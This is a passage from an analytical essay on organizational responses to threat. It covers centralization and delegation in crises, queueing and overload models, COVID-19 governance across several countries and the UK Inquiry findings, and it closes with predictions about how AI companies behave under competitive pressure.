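The results for research contracts suggest why. Under a contract, outsiders do the research but the drug company's managers decide whether to develop it, whereas partners in an alliance decide together. The 14 industry professionals whom Kapoor and Klueter interviewed said that a start-up or university has to push its discovery forward, while a large company has many other projects. After an acquisition, the buyer usually tried to keep the start-up's scientists involved in decisions. If this explanation is right, moving work out of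 the parent organization achieves little unless some authority over it moves too.

The evidence for that point is weaker than the evidence on in-house research. Companies signed few gene therapy contracts, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds to a doubling, a range that includes the estimate for alliances. Acquisitions raise another problem because a purchase counted if the start-up already had products in development. Some of the later trials may therefore reflect how advanced the start-up's work was when the company bought it.

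Kapoor and Klueter's study tests the remedy but not the effect of threat, because they did not measure whether managers felt threatened. It also shows that routine rigidity and resource rigidity can be hard to tell apart. A company that pays for research and then refuses to pay for a trial is following its usual process for choosing products, which looks like routine rigidity, but it is also declining to invest, which looks like resource rigidity at a later stage.

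### Two booksellers and the case against separation

According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest by the business school ESCP of the replication by König and colleagues, a separate unit can develop its own identity and a spirit of freedom. Its members then come to see gains and feel in control, which encourages them to experiment. This supports Gilbert's remedy and adds a reason for it, which is that the unit's members see an opportunity partly because they no longer think of themselves as booksellers or newspaper people with something to lose.

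American bookselling offers a counterexample. IESE Insight's *How did Barnes & Noble survive the threat of Amazon?* summarizes a study of the two largest chains, Barnes & Noble and Borders, between 1996 and 2011. Both saw Amazon as a major threat and invested in online sales. Barnes & Noble combined its online business with its stores, merged their inventory systems and tied staff incentives to both online and store sales. Borders treated online sales as a side project, eventually handed them to Amazon, and went bankrupt in 2011, while Barnes & Noble survived.

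The study attributes the difference largely to how the chief executives talked about the internet. For more than a decade, Barnes & Noble's chief executives presented it as an opportunity, with specific plans and a role for employees, while Borders' leaders were vaguer. The study covers only two companies, and the cause could run the other way, because a chief executive can more easily speak with conviction about an online business that is doing well. IESE Insight also applies the lesson to companies facing artificial intelligence, but the evidence comes from booksellers.

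Borders is a weak test of Gilbert's remedy. A separate unit is supposed to give a company people with the ability to learn a new business and the authority to pursue it, but Borders left that learning to its main competitor. Barnes & Noble challenges the remedy more seriously, because it changed its routines without separating the two businesses. It could use its hundreds of stores to take online orders and let customers search for books at kiosks, which Amazon could not do. A newspaper's website could use its reporters but not its printing presses. Separation may therefore work best when the new business needs little from the old one.

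## When centralized decisions help and when they harm

Several newspapers did better after moving their websites into separate units, but inquiries into the Enschede and Volendam disasters found that local emergency services could not cope alone and needed to work together. The tendency to centralize under threat can't explain when central control helps. Explaining that requires evidence about how central control affects decisions and how the performance of centralized and decentralized organizations compares.

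### What an organization gains and loses

A central authority can settle conflicts that the parties can't settle themselves. If two towns plan to evacuate across the same bridge in opposite directions, each plan may be sensible on its own, but together they would be disastrous. Someone with authority over both towns can choose one plan, which everyone can then follow without checking what the others are doing. A central authority can also send scarce equipment where it is most needed, whereas a town with six pumps has reason to keep them all in case its own river rises.

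However, sending a question up the hierarchy and waiting for an answer takes time, and knowledge gets lost on the way. Supporters of centralization argue that managers at each level usefully screen and condense what they pass on. But the public administration scholar Hala Altamimi notes in an article for ICMA, an association of local government managers, that employees can also delay reports, distort them or share only what serves their own interests.

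Central control can also spread a single mistake everywhere. Suppose a national agency chooses one type of flood barrier for 20 towns and has a 10 percent chance of choosing badly, while a town choosing for itself has a 20 percent chance. On average, the agency leaves two towns badly protected and local choice leaves four. But the agency also has a 10 percent chance of leaving all 20 badly protected, which is practically impossible if the towns make their mistakes independently. The better average may not be worth that risk if flooded towns need help from their neighbors. Local choice reduces the risk much less if the towns all hire the same consultant, because they may then all make the same mistake.

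### Overload at the top

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a simple estimate of how long decisions take:

W = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

W is the average time between a question reaching the top team and the team settling it. Suppose the team can settle 10 questions a day.

| Situation | Decisions reaching the top each day | Average time to settle one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 6 | 0.25 days |
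| Crisis | 9.5 | 2 days |
| Crisis, with 40 percent delegated | 5.7 | 0.23 days |
| The same, but half of the delegated decisions come back | 7.6 | 0.42 days |

In the crisis, a 58 percent increase in workload makes the delay eight times as long. The team still spends only a tenth of a day on the average decision, so the other 1.9 days are waiting time. Delegating 40 percent of the decisions makes the top team slightly faster than it was in normal times.

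The formula assumes that questions arrive at random, the team answers them one at a time in order of arrival, and the time each one needs varies widely. It also assumes these conditions last long enough for the queue to reach a steady length. Real teams deal with urgent matters first, which protects the most important decisions but makes the rest wait longer. If more than 10 questions arrive a day, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows until the surge ends.

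If the staff who receive the delegated decisions can settle only five a day, each takes about 0.83 days. The average across all 9.5 decisions is then about 0.47 days, still less than a quarter of the original delay.

Delegation reduces coordination. Some delegated decisions will conflict with others and come back to the top team to resolve, as in the last row of the table. If every delegated decision came back, delegation would save the top team no time. The formula also leaves out conflicts that nobody notices in time, such as two units each counting on the same generator.

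By the same formula, merging teams that do similar work can speed up decisions. If two separate teams can each settle five decisions a day and receive three, each decision takes half a day on average, including waiting time. A merged team that can settle 10 and receives six takes a quarter of a day, because no one sits idle while colleagues have a backlog. But the merged team has to work twice as fast as either original team, which it won't do if every member has to attend every discussion.

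### When mistakes create more work

In the queue formula, a rushed decision is as good as a careful one. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, modeled a headquarters that makes more mistakes as it gets busier, and whose mistakes then come back as extra work:

commands next period = requests from the field + new orders from above

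requests next period = K × commands × share of commands that are wrong

K is the number of new requests that each wrong command causes. The share of wrong commands follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero at low workloads and climbing steeply as the workload approaches a limit:

share wrong = 1 − 1/(1 + e^((commands − a)/b))

Here *a* is the workload at which half of the commands are wrong, and *b* sets how gradually errors rise.

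A small increase in new orders can make the number of commands grow out of control. Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 1 and K is 2. With six new orders per period, the number of commands from headquarters settles at about 6.3, of which 2.4 percent are wrong. With 6.5 new orders, it never settles. It rises from 6.5 to 8 over eight rounds of commands and requests, then passes 30 within four more. But if field staff can correct most mistakes themselves, so that K is only 0.5, the same 6.5 orders lead to a stable 6.6 commands, of which about 3 percent are wrong.

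Hubbard and colleagues also simulated a larger hierarchy, in which an overloaded unit overloaded its superior, who then overloaded other subordinates. Performance hardly changed as the workload rose, then suddenly collapsed, so leaders may have little warning while results are still good. Adding a coordinator who redirected work away from struggling units raised the workload at which performance collapsed.

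Hubbard and colleagues recommend orders that state a goal and leave the method to subordinates. They also recommend "command by negation," in which subordinates carry out their plan unless a superior objects, over "command by permission," in which they wait for approval. Under command by negation, work continues even if an overloaded superior overlooks a message. The gendarmes at Heizel, by contrast, were waiting for orders from a commander they could not reach.

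The model is abstract, and its parameters do not come from any real organization. Laboratory experiments support the S-shaped curve for simple tasks, but Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge little such evidence for complex decisions by teams. The model also has no penalty for units that act at cross-purposes, so it may overstate the benefits of delegation.

### Local government in Wales and the United States

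Studies that measure performance are less one-sided. *Centralization, Organizational Strategy and Public Service Performance* (Andrews et al., 2009) lists nine earlier studies of public organizations. Centralization was associated with worse performance in five, better performance in one, and no significant difference in two. In the ninth, which covered 67 employment agencies in New York, centralized agencies had higher output but their staff considered them less effective. Three of the five studies that found worse performance also relied on people's perceptions, and employees who have a say in decisions may rate the results more favorably.

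To avoid this problem, Andrews and colleagues used official indicators that auditors had checked. They examined 53 departments of Welsh local authorities and combined 29 indicators, such as exam results and road casualties, into performance scores for 2002–2003. They surveyed managers to get two measures of centralization: whether strategy came from the chief executive and the senior management team, and how far staff took part in decisions.

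Neither hierarchy nor participation had a clear effect by itself. Their coefficients were −0.020 and −0.019, with standard errors of 0.020 and 0.017, so both could easily be due to chance. Their relationship with performance depended on the department's strategy. Centralization went with better performance in departments that concentrated on doing their core work efficiently, while staff participation did so in departments that looked for new services and methods. Adding these combinations of structure and strategy to the statistical models raised the share of variation they explained from 63 to 73 percent for hierarchy, and from 68 to 78 percent for participation.

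Innovative departments gained from consulting their staff, but a flatter hierarchy made no clear difference. An organization may therefore get much of the benefit of local knowledge by listening to employees, without giving them the final decision. In departments that changed only under outside pressure, neither hierarchy nor staff consultation made a difference. Andrews and colleagues suggest that outside events may have largely determined those departments' decisions.

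One manager in an efficiency-minded department told the researchers that senior leaders had centralized decisions as conditions became more hostile, and that this had reduced inconsistencies. The threat-rigidity model also predicts centralization under threat, but this manager saw the result as an improvement. Only 29 percent of the managers surveyed responded, and 53 departments is a small sample for comparing so many combinations. The researchers controlled for the previous year's performance, which reduces but does not remove the risk that good results had shaped the structure.

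Altamimi, Liu and Jimenez (2023), in *Not Too Much, Not Too Little*, studied organizations under more obvious pressure, using a national survey of midsized and large US city governments. These governments faced a severe budget crisis after the 2007–2009 recession, according to *You centralize so that you can decentralize* (2025), a Leadership Reverie blog post on the research. The researchers ranked cities from those where the chief executive made all major decisions to those where lower-level employees helped shape strategy. They then examined how far each city had carried out four kinds of change: reorganization, contracting out services, adopting technology and using performance information.

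Cities in the middle of the ladder generally did better than those at either end, although the best position depended on the change. Altamimi explains in the ICMA article that a reorganization disrupts jobs and provokes resistance, so it helps to involve department heads, who have influence over their staff. A new computer system may make employees' work easier, so they have less reason to resist it and can usefully take part in the decision.

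The study measured whether cities carried out changes, not whether services improved. A chief executive and a few department heads might efficiently carry out a bad reorganization.

### Losing coordinators at the World Trade Center

Organizations that rely on a few coordinators also have to cope with losing them. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, 17 units of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey communicated by handheld radio, with a few people in each unit handling much of the traffic. Earlier research had found that these networks could lose random members and stay connected, but were vulnerable to losing their busiest members. It assumed that the remaining members would not change whom they called.

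Livas, Renshaw and Butts (2023), in *Calling The Dead*, simulated what might happen if some of a unit's members fell silent. They kept the first half of each unit's real calls, silenced between 5 and 50 percent of its members, and simulated 600 further calls using a model fitted to that unit's behavior. The remaining members did not know who had fallen silent, so they wasted some calls on people who could not answer.

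| Who fell silent first | Calls wasted, units trained for emergencies | Calls wasted, other units |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest members | 31% | 27% |
| Formal coordinators | 23% | 14% |
| Random members | 12% | 10% |

The trained units wasted more calls in every case, and the gap was widest when they lost their formal coordinators. Livas and colleagues suggest that these units depended more on official roles and standard procedures.

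Still, the survivors found other people to talk to. On average, news from one person could reach 22 percent of the remaining members through later calls, compared with 11 percent in simulations without losses. About 80 percent of the members who had not yet made a call when the losses occurred later made one, compared with 41 percent in the simulations. People who seem to contribute little in normal times may therefore be a useful reserve.

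Part of this improvement may come from the simulation design. Every simulation ran for 600 more calls regardless of how many people remained, so each survivor had to make more calls. In a real emergency, a unit that has lost half its members may well make fewer calls. Livas and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not measure how effective the response was. Better-connected survivors could still spread a false report or make poor decisions.

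### Central priorities and local methods

Leaders can also centralize some parts of a response and leave others to people on the scene. Moorkamp and colleagues drew three principles for doing this from 85 interviews about Dutch operations in Afghanistan, in Ukraine after the downing of Flight MH17 in 2014, and on the Caribbean island of Sint-Maarten after Hurricane Irma in 2017.

The first principle is that leaders should set a few priorities and revise them as they learn more. After the loss of MH17, the Dutch cabinet chose three: bringing home the victims' remains, investigating the crash and bringing those responsible to justice. In Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, commanders changed their main goal from reconstruction to enforcing peace because patrols had found the area more dangerous than expected.

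Responders should also adapt existing procedures instead of following or discarding them entirely. After the MH17 disaster, Dutch officials used only parts of the national crisis handbook and created a steering group that was not in it. The group coordinated the ministries but let the task force in Ukraine run its own operations. On Sint-Maarten, marines replaced their hurricane protocol with methods from a recent mission in Mali. They kept a central pool of people and formed patrols from it as needed.

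The third principle is to put people with different skills in the same unit. Before a second hurricane reached Sint-Maarten, engineers and infantry formed mixed platoons. In the overload model, a platoon that can both clear a road and guard it sends fewer requests to headquarters because it needs less help.

The three cases show that central direction and local autonomy can coexist, but they don't show how much each principle contributed, because Moorkamp and colleagues didn't compare the cases with similar operations that ignored the principles. Military units also share training and a chain of command, which makes it easier to let them act independently. Civilian agencies that have never worked together may need more supervision.

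*Crisis management from a relational perspective* (2024) points to a similar mixture among organizations. It examined three networks that dealt with cross-border crises and found moderately high centralization along with many two-way ties. In such a network, though, centralization means that a few organizations have most of the contacts, and they may have no authority over the others.

### Roberts's case against centralism

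Other researchers doubt that governments should rely on central control even when it seems to work. In *The temptation and danger of centralisation*, Roberts (2025) responded to proposals to give the European Union's institutions more power over foreign and defense policy. Roberts uses "centralism" to mean the belief that concentrating power at the top leads to faster and better decisions, fewer bad compromises and smoother execution.

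Roberts argues that a century of experience contradicts each of these expectations. Leaders at the top may be badly informed, short of time or not capable enough. Centralized governments can still suffer from factions and stagnation, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s, and when the center stops working, the whole system suffers. Orders also pass through long chains of officials, who may not carry them out. Nikita Khrushchev compared the Soviet bureaucracy to a "tub full of dough." Roberts adds that such systems are hard to reform because they are difficult to understand and many groups benefit from keeping them as they are.

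Some of these problems come from size as much as from centralization. Roberts cites American healthcare as a system that is hard to reform, but the federal government shares control of it with the states, private insurers and employers. Breaking up central authority would not necessarily shorten the chain of officials or remove the groups that resist change.

The best reply to Roberts is that decentralized governments fail too, especially when one government's choices affect the others. A European country that spends little on defense still benefits from its neighbors' armies, so each has reason to spend too little. Leadership Reverie notes that the United States had very weak central oversight under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, before the Constitution gave the federal government powers over defense, currency and trade between states. Local leaders can also abuse their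 power. *Centralization, Elite Capture, and Service Provision* (2025) points out that the usual case for local government assumes powerful local groups do less damage than powerful national ones, an assumption that needs testing.

Roberts accepts much of this, and describes the choice as between two seriously flawed forms of government. He worries mainly that during a crisis people forget the long-term harms of centralization. That is a good reason to give emergency powers an end date, but a weaker reason to refuse them. His argument is also about whole political systems over decades, so it doesn't show that a national agency should avoid taking charge of medical supplies for three months.

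### Which decisions should move upward

Interdependence is the strongest reason to centralize. If opening a dam floods the next town, the two towns need a common decision, but it need not come from only a few people. In the psychologist Alex Bavelas's experiments, which Livas and colleagues recount, groups with centralized communication learned faster and made fewer errors. Later work found that such groups do well when a task divides into separate parts, but can do badly at tasks such as negotiation among many parties.

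Whether centralization helps also depends on who has the relevant knowledge. A nurse can see that a patient is getting worse, but only someone with reports from every hospital knows which ones have free beds. The nurse should therefore be able to call for treatment without asking the ministry, while a regional or national office allocates the beds.

An unfamiliar crisis can favor either centralized or local decisions. For familiar emergencies, leaders can agree on rules in advance and let staff apply them. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Leadership Reverie quotes, argued in 1977 that efficient organizations centralize in this way in order to decentralize. When nobody knows what works, people can learn more from several local attempts than from a single national plan, as long as someone compares the results and the failures do limited harm.

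As the early crisis and disaster studies suggested, when time is short, central leaders are better placed to make one large decision, but people on the scene are better placed to make hundreds of small ones. If all the small decisions went to the top, they would back up even if leaders made each one quickly.

Command by negation works only while a superior can still stop or undo the action. Irreversible decisions that affect many people may therefore need approval in advance, even if this causes delay. But approval by a single authority is not enough if the plan will apply everywhere, since a mistake would then be widespread and permanent. Trying the plan in one place first would reduce that risk.

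These conditions can favor local control of one decision and central control of another in the same emergency. Suppose a tank at a riverside chemical plant begins to leak. The engineer on duty should close the valve at once, because the engineer knows the equipment and can reopen the valve later. Draining the tank into the river might also stop the leak, but it would poison the water of every town downstream. An authority responsible for those towns should make that decision and tell the engineer beforehand what to do if it can't be reached.

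## Centralized and decentralized government in the COVID-19 pandemic, 2020 onward

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, so researchers can compare how different governments responded to the same virus. With other crises, they often have to compare different events, such as a flood in one country and a riot in another, which makes it hard to tell whether the government or the event explains the response. The pandemic also met Hermann's definition of a crisis because it threatened many lives, left little time to decide and took most governments by surprise.

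Centralization could mean a national government taking over decisions from regions, or a few leaders and advisers taking them over from cabinets and parliaments. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely ran their own responses, but in London a handful of ministers and advisers made many of the UK government's most important decisions.

### Thirteen countries in 2020

In *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises*, Kleider and Toubeau (2026) compared who controlled public health measures, such as lockdown rules, in 13 countries with elected regional governments over four periods of 2020. In a coordinated response, regions kept their powers and helped shape a national approach. In a centralized response, the national government took control. In an uncoordinated response, regions set their own policies without the national government.

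| Country | Response in 2020 | Conditions that help explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Coordinated | Established bodies for joint decisions, and parties that largely agreed about restrictions |
| Australia, Austria | Mostly coordinated | Established joint bodies, few regions and no deep regional divide |
| France, Japan, Norway | Centralized throughout | Regions with limited powers and no say in national decisions |
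| Italy | Centralized from March | Strong regions, but no established system for deciding jointly |
| Switzerland | Centralized once the outbreak began | Many regions and a risk of conflicting rules |
| Belgium, Spain | Coordinated at first, centralized as infections rose, later coordinated again | Established joint bodies, but a fast-growing outbreak |
| United States | Uncoordinated | Parties that disagreed about restrictions, and many states |
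| United Kingdom, Canada | Uncoordinated | Parties that disagreed, and no established joint bodies |

Of the 13 countries, only Italy, Switzerland, Belgium and Spain clearly shifted power from regions to the national government. France, Japan and Norway also seem to fit the crisis-centralization thesis, but they were already centralized in January and February, before the first restrictions, so little authority had to move. The sample leaves out countries without elected regional governments, so it can't show how common centralization was worldwide.

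Switzerland shifted most clearly toward central control. On 16 March 2020, its national executive declared an "extraordinary situation," which let it impose measures on all 26 cantons until the status ended on 19 June. Kleider and Toubeau found this hard to explain, because Switzerland had joint institutions and like-minded governing parties. They suggest that negotiating with so many cantons may have been too burdensome. A group of *n* governments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Switzerland's 26 cantons form 325 pairs and Germany's 16 states form 120. But governments can also meet all at once, as Germany's did.

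On 22 March 2020, Chancellor Merkel and the leaders of the German states agreed on limits to personal contact, which the states then put into force. In April 2021, after states had applied joint agreements unevenly, a federal law imposed uniform restrictions on districts with high infection rates. This brought Germany closer to the centralization that the threat-rigidity thesis predicts, but the law lapsed at the end of June. In the United States, California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March 2020, while several states never issued such an order.

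Belgium's national government took charge of the response in March 2020, and parliament gave it special powers for three months. Kleider and Toubeau found that regions later regained influence, which suggests that centralization can be temporary even while a threat persists.

To explain these differences, Kleider and Toubeau used a method that scores each case from 0 to 1 on every condition and outcome. It tests whether a condition is necessary by checking that it is present wherever the outcome is:

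consistency = sum of the smaller of the two scores in each case / sum of the outcome scores

Suppose three countries score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on coordination, the outcome, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on having joint institutions, the condition. The smaller of each country's two scores add up to 2.3, and the outcome scores add up to 2.4. Dividing 2.3 by 2.4 gives a consistency of 0.96. By convention, a condition needs a consistency of at least 0.9 to count as necessary.

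From March to December 2020, joint institutions scored 0.904 as a condition for coordinating rather than centralizing. Disagreement between the parties in national and regional government scored 0.950 for uncoordinated responses. A fast-spreading outbreak scored 0.880 for centralization and 0.853 for coordination, and Kleider and Toubeau conclude that the size of the outbreak pushed governments toward both. On this evidence, threat encouraged a joint national response, but institutions and party politics helped determine whether governments negotiated it or imposed it.

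The result for joint institutions only narrowly passes the test, and it drops to 0.873 if January and February are included. The 52 observations come from just 13 countries, so they are far from independent.

### National rules issued by Dutch regions

The Netherlands is harder to classify as centralized or decentralized. Szmulewicz Ramírez (2025), in *Governing decentralised States during the Covid-19 pandemic*, studied its response using documents and interviews. On 12 March 2020, the government raised the emergency to a level at which the chairs of the 25 safety regions took over the emergency powers of more than 300 municipalities. The chairs, who are mayors themselves, then issued legally binding ordinances for their regions.

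The regional ordinances followed binding instructions from an emergency cabinet led by the prime minister. They were based on model ordinances, and the health and security ministries wrote almost all the content of those models. Becker and colleagues, whom Szmulewicz Ramírez cites, compared 559 regional ordinances from before 1 December 2020 with 17 models and found very few differences. Some regions were stricter, for instance by closing shared campsite facilities over Easter to keep tourists away.

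The rules were signed by 25 decision-makers but written mainly by two ministries, so how centralized the response appears depends on which group a researcher examines. Authority also shifted within local government, from elected councils to mayors, whom the national government appoints. Councils had little influence on the rules and few practical ways to hold the regional chairs to account.

However, similar rules don't prove that the regions were simply obeying orders. Ministries asked the chairs beforehand whether the public would accept a measure and whether the police could enforce it. Szmulewicz Ramírez also points to the Dutch tradition of consensus, high trust, and the risk that an outbreak in one region would fill hospitals in another. Some mayors limited enforcement of rules they disagreed with. The public generally accepted the measures. The main exception was the national curfew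 in the winter of 2021, which led to riots in many cities. Because a curfew is unusually intrusive, the riots may have had little to do with who imposed it.

### Four governments in the United Kingdom

The best-documented shift of authority from a cabinet to a small group took place in London. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, covers decisions by the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

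The UK government was slow to centralize. In January and February 2020, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the government's emergency committee, COBR. Prime Minister Boris Johnson took over in early March, and Hallett concluded that he should have done so by 18 February. On 16 March, the government created four groups of ministers to share the work. Their responsibilities overlapped, and some chairs had to scrutinize their own departments. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had tried to delegate through the groups, but that so many decisions were difficult and sensitive that they came back to him.

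In April, while Johnson was ill, four senior ministers known as the Quad began meeting, and he continued to convene them after he returned. Two smaller committees, one for strategy and one for operations, replaced the four groups around the end of May.

The full Cabinet often learned of decisions too late to change them. COBR decided on the first lockdown, and the Cabinet discussed it only after the public announcement. The Quad agreed how to ease that lockdown, and the Cabinet received the plan for approval a day before publication. The operations committee decided on England's second lockdown, and the Cabinet heard a few hours before the public, when the media were already discussing it. Johnson and Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister, both told the Inquiry that the Cabinet had made the key decisions. The sequence of events instead supports the account of Mark Sedwill, then head of the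 civil service, who recalled having to remind Johnson to involve ministers in forming a decision as well as approving it.

In Scotland, First Minister Nicola Sturgeon and a few colleagues made many decisions that the Cabinet then ratified. They often discussed these decisions in "Gold Command" meetings, which had no formal minutes and usually took place the day before the Cabinet met. The meetings began on 24 August 2020, five months after the first lockdown, so the initial shock can't fully explain them. The Cabinet also delegated some decisions to Sturgeon herself, for example when the Alpha variant emerged that December.

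Wales, by contrast, opened its Cabinet meetings to all ministers and deputy ministers on 23 March 2020. It also shared information with opposition leaders and local authorities. The Inquiry found only two occasions when First Minister Mark Drakeford had to settle a question because the Cabinet could not agree.

Even so, Drakeford and the education minister decided between themselves on 18 March to close schools two days later. Sturgeon and her deputy reached the same decision at about the same time, although the Scottish Cabinet had agreed on 17 March to keep considering the evidence. The two governments briefly acted alike when they had very little time, as Hermann would have expected.

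Northern Ireland had too little central authority. Five parties shared power, and ministers largely controlled their own departments. Their joint committee, the Executive, left the response mostly to the health department until mid-March. The Executive's two leaders could not direct other ministers and sometimes learned of the health department's plans from the media. Only two of 85 trained civil servants volunteered to staff an emergency center, and the head of the civil service had no power to assign others.

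According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the four governments also differed in how they handled the second wave in autumn 2020.

| Government | Who made the main decisions | Response in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK (for England) | Small groups of ministers and advisers | Weak restrictions despite warnings, then a lockdown on 5 November |
| Scotland | First minister and a few colleagues | Quick, strict local measures, slower growth in cases and no nationwide lockdown |
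| Wales | Full Cabinet, usually by consensus | Advice to act on 5 October, two-week lockdown from 23 October |
| Northern Ireland | Separate departments and a divided Executive | Four weeks of restrictions from 16 October, despite advice that six were necessary |

Hallett suggested that the UK government might have acted earlier if it had made proper use of its Cabinet. This is doubtful because the Welsh government, which consulted most widely, took 18 days to act on clear advice. Scotland and the UK government both concentrated decisions, but only Scotland moved quickly. All four governments acted too late at the start of the pandemic and again when the Alpha variant spread. The comparison can't isolate the effect of centralization, because there are only four cases and they also differed in population density and in the course of their outbreaks. But it gives little reason to think that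 either a small group or a full cabinet reliably acts faster.

### Missing information and the influenza plan

The Inquiry also heard evidence of restricted information. Helen MacNamara, a senior civil servant, said centralization had worsened "a narrowed perspective" in the UK government. Most of the ministers and advisers managing the response were men, and MacNamara said they gave little thought to the effect of lockdowns on domestic abuse. Johnson accepted that men had dominated too many meetings but denied that decisions had ignored women. The wider Cabinet was more diverse, so bypassing it excluded people who might have raised such problems.

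Besides bringing in more ministers, a government can broaden the advice they receive. The Institute for Government, a think tank, points out that no cabinet can fully represent a country, and recommends making sure that this advice covers the effects on different groups. According to MacNamara, this was harder because a single team of officials prepared the decisions and argued for a course of action, so ministers heard fewer of the competing arguments that other departments would normally have made.

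Some information was lost before power became concentrated in Downing Street. In early 2020, the health department gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that the department's most senior official failed to correct the false impression Hancock had given. The problem was arguably too little central control, since the prime minister's office could have checked these claims sooner had it been leading the response. That office could also have made better use of scientists. The Inquiry praised the speed and quality of the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, but found that ministers had not given it clear objectives.

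The UK's plans for an influenza pandemic may be an example of a dominant response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, was outdated and had never been properly tested. Ireland (2024) reports in *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* that Hallett concluded the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

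The statistician Thomas House disagreed, telling the Science Media Centre that the contrast between influenza and COVID-19 made little sense. Another expert quoted by the centre noted that planners had not considered holding back a wave of infection until vaccines were ready, which would have been a weakness against influenza too. On this view, planners were wrong to assume that a pandemic could not be stopped, whichever virus caused it.

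The government's first approach to COVID-19, slowing the spread, fit that assumption. But the Inquiry found that officials neither applied nor adapted the 2011 strategy, and eventually abandoned it. By 13 March 2020, it was clear that merely slowing the spread could overwhelm hospitals, and the government imposed a lockdown ten days later. The Inquiry judged this too slow, but it was still a large change of policy in a short time.

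Familiar methods also helped in at least one case. The government modeled its strategy and operations committees on those it had used to manage the UK's departure from the European Union. The new committees worked better than the four ministerial groups, which it had improvised in March.

### Deaths, speed and trust

The Inquiry's best-known estimate, based on modeling, suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. This estimate reflects the effect of delay, not of centralization, because either a small group or a full cabinet could have chosen the earlier date.

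Kleider and Toubeau explain how countries responded but don't assess how well the responses worked. Comparing death rates in their centralized and coordinated countries could be badly misleading, because severe outbreaks make centralization more likely.

Suppose a severe outbreak kills 100 people per 100,000 and a mild one kills 20, and centralization reduces either figure by a tenth. Eight of ten countries with severe outbreaks centralize, as do two of ten countries with mild outbreaks. The average death rate is then about 76 per 100,000 in the centralized countries and 36 in the others, so centralization appears to double the death rate even though it reduced deaths in every country that adopted it.

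The date of the first wave matters too. If infections double every four days, an outbreak that starts a week earlier is more than three times as large on any given day. Two governments that imposed the same rules on the same date could therefore have very different results. Older populations also have more deaths from the same number of infections. Because countries counted COVID-19 deaths differently, researchers often use excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would predict. Excess deaths are easier to compare across countries but still reflect differences in age and timing.

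State capacity can also make centralization look worse than it is. A country with well-run regional health services has less need to centralize and may also have fewer deaths, even if local control itself saves no one. Following one country over time does not fully solve the problem. Switzerland gave up its extraordinary powers after infections had fallen, so comparing the weeks before and after would mix the effects of local control and a smaller outbreak.

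Trust may affect both how governments centralize and how well centralization works. Szmulewicz Ramírez describes the Dutch response as comparatively successful and attributes its uniform rules partly to trust and long cooperation. If that is right, the same arrangement might fail in a country where mayors and ministers distrust each other. In Scotland, where power was highly concentrated, 67 percent of adults in early 2021 trusted the government to provide information about COVID-19. Centralization and public trust can therefore coexist, though the figure does not show that one produced the other. The Inquiry found that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers undermined public confidence.

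### What happened to the added powers

Many of the formal powers ended, including the Swiss and German measures. Most of the temporary powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, and the strategy and operations committees stopped work that September. In the Netherlands, a temporary law replaced the regional ordinances with national rules in December 2020 and lapsed in May 2022 after the Senate refused to extend it.

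Hungary shows how emergency rule can outlast its original cause. In March 2020, its parliament let the government rule by decree without a fixed end date. The government gave up that power in June but declared a new state of emergency in November. In May 2022, days before the November declaration lapsed, it declared another state of emergency because of the war in Ukraine.

Temporary arrangements can also survive as plans for the next emergency. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) describes crisis guidance, updated in 2025, that makes a strategy committee and an operations committee, supported by a central taskforce, the default for a long crisis. The Inquiry had recommended this structure but had also asked for an explicit role for the full Cabinet. The Cabinet Office did not set out that role, and it left the choice of committees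 to the prime minister of the day.

The Inquiry also wanted emergency regulations made without parliament's prior approval to expire, typically within two months. It wanted ministers to report to parliament every two months on their use of emergency powers. The Cabinet Office agreed that such limits can be useful but said that governments should decide case by case. This leaves the decision to ministers during a crisis, when they have the strongest reasons to avoid limits. The government has promised to review the UK's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act, by March 2027.

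In the Netherlands, the body where the 25 regional chairs meet may have gained lasting influence. Some reports have called for giving it a stronger legal position. Szmulewicz Ramírez warns that without a clear legal framework, its influence could permanently weaken local councils and the provinces. Formal rules could make the chairs more accountable but also make an emergency arrangement harder to undo.

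Northern Ireland may end up with more central authority than it had in 2020. The Inquiry recommended reviewing whether Northern Ireland's two leaders should be able to jointly direct other ministers in an emergency, and whether the head of the civil service should be able to reassign staff. The UK government replied that Northern Ireland's Executive and parties should consider how to make any changes.

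## AI developers under threat, 2022 to 2026

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could check ministers' recollections against minutes and messages. Companies that build advanced AI seldom publish such records, so most of the evidence about their decisions comes from their own incident reports, leaked memos and anonymous employees. That evidence is still enough to check roughly whether findings about other organizations also hold for these companies.

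### What to expect from a threatened AI company

The predictions in this table are inferences from that research, not findings about AI developers.

| Situation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival overtakes the company, and staff expect to catch up | Staff close ranks behind their leaders | More dissent and resignations |
| Staff blame the company itself for a failure | Dissent grows and leaders' control loosens | Staff rally behind their leaders |
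| Leaders perceive a serious threat | Money moves faster than safety routines | Routines change as quickly as budgets |
| The company trails its rivals but has large reserves | It takes more risk | It becomes more cautious |
| The company is close to failure | It takes less risk | It gambles |

The predictions about staff follow the 1981 model's account of blame and expected success. The prediction about money comes from Gilbert's study of newspapers, and the predictions about risk come from the shifting-focus model.

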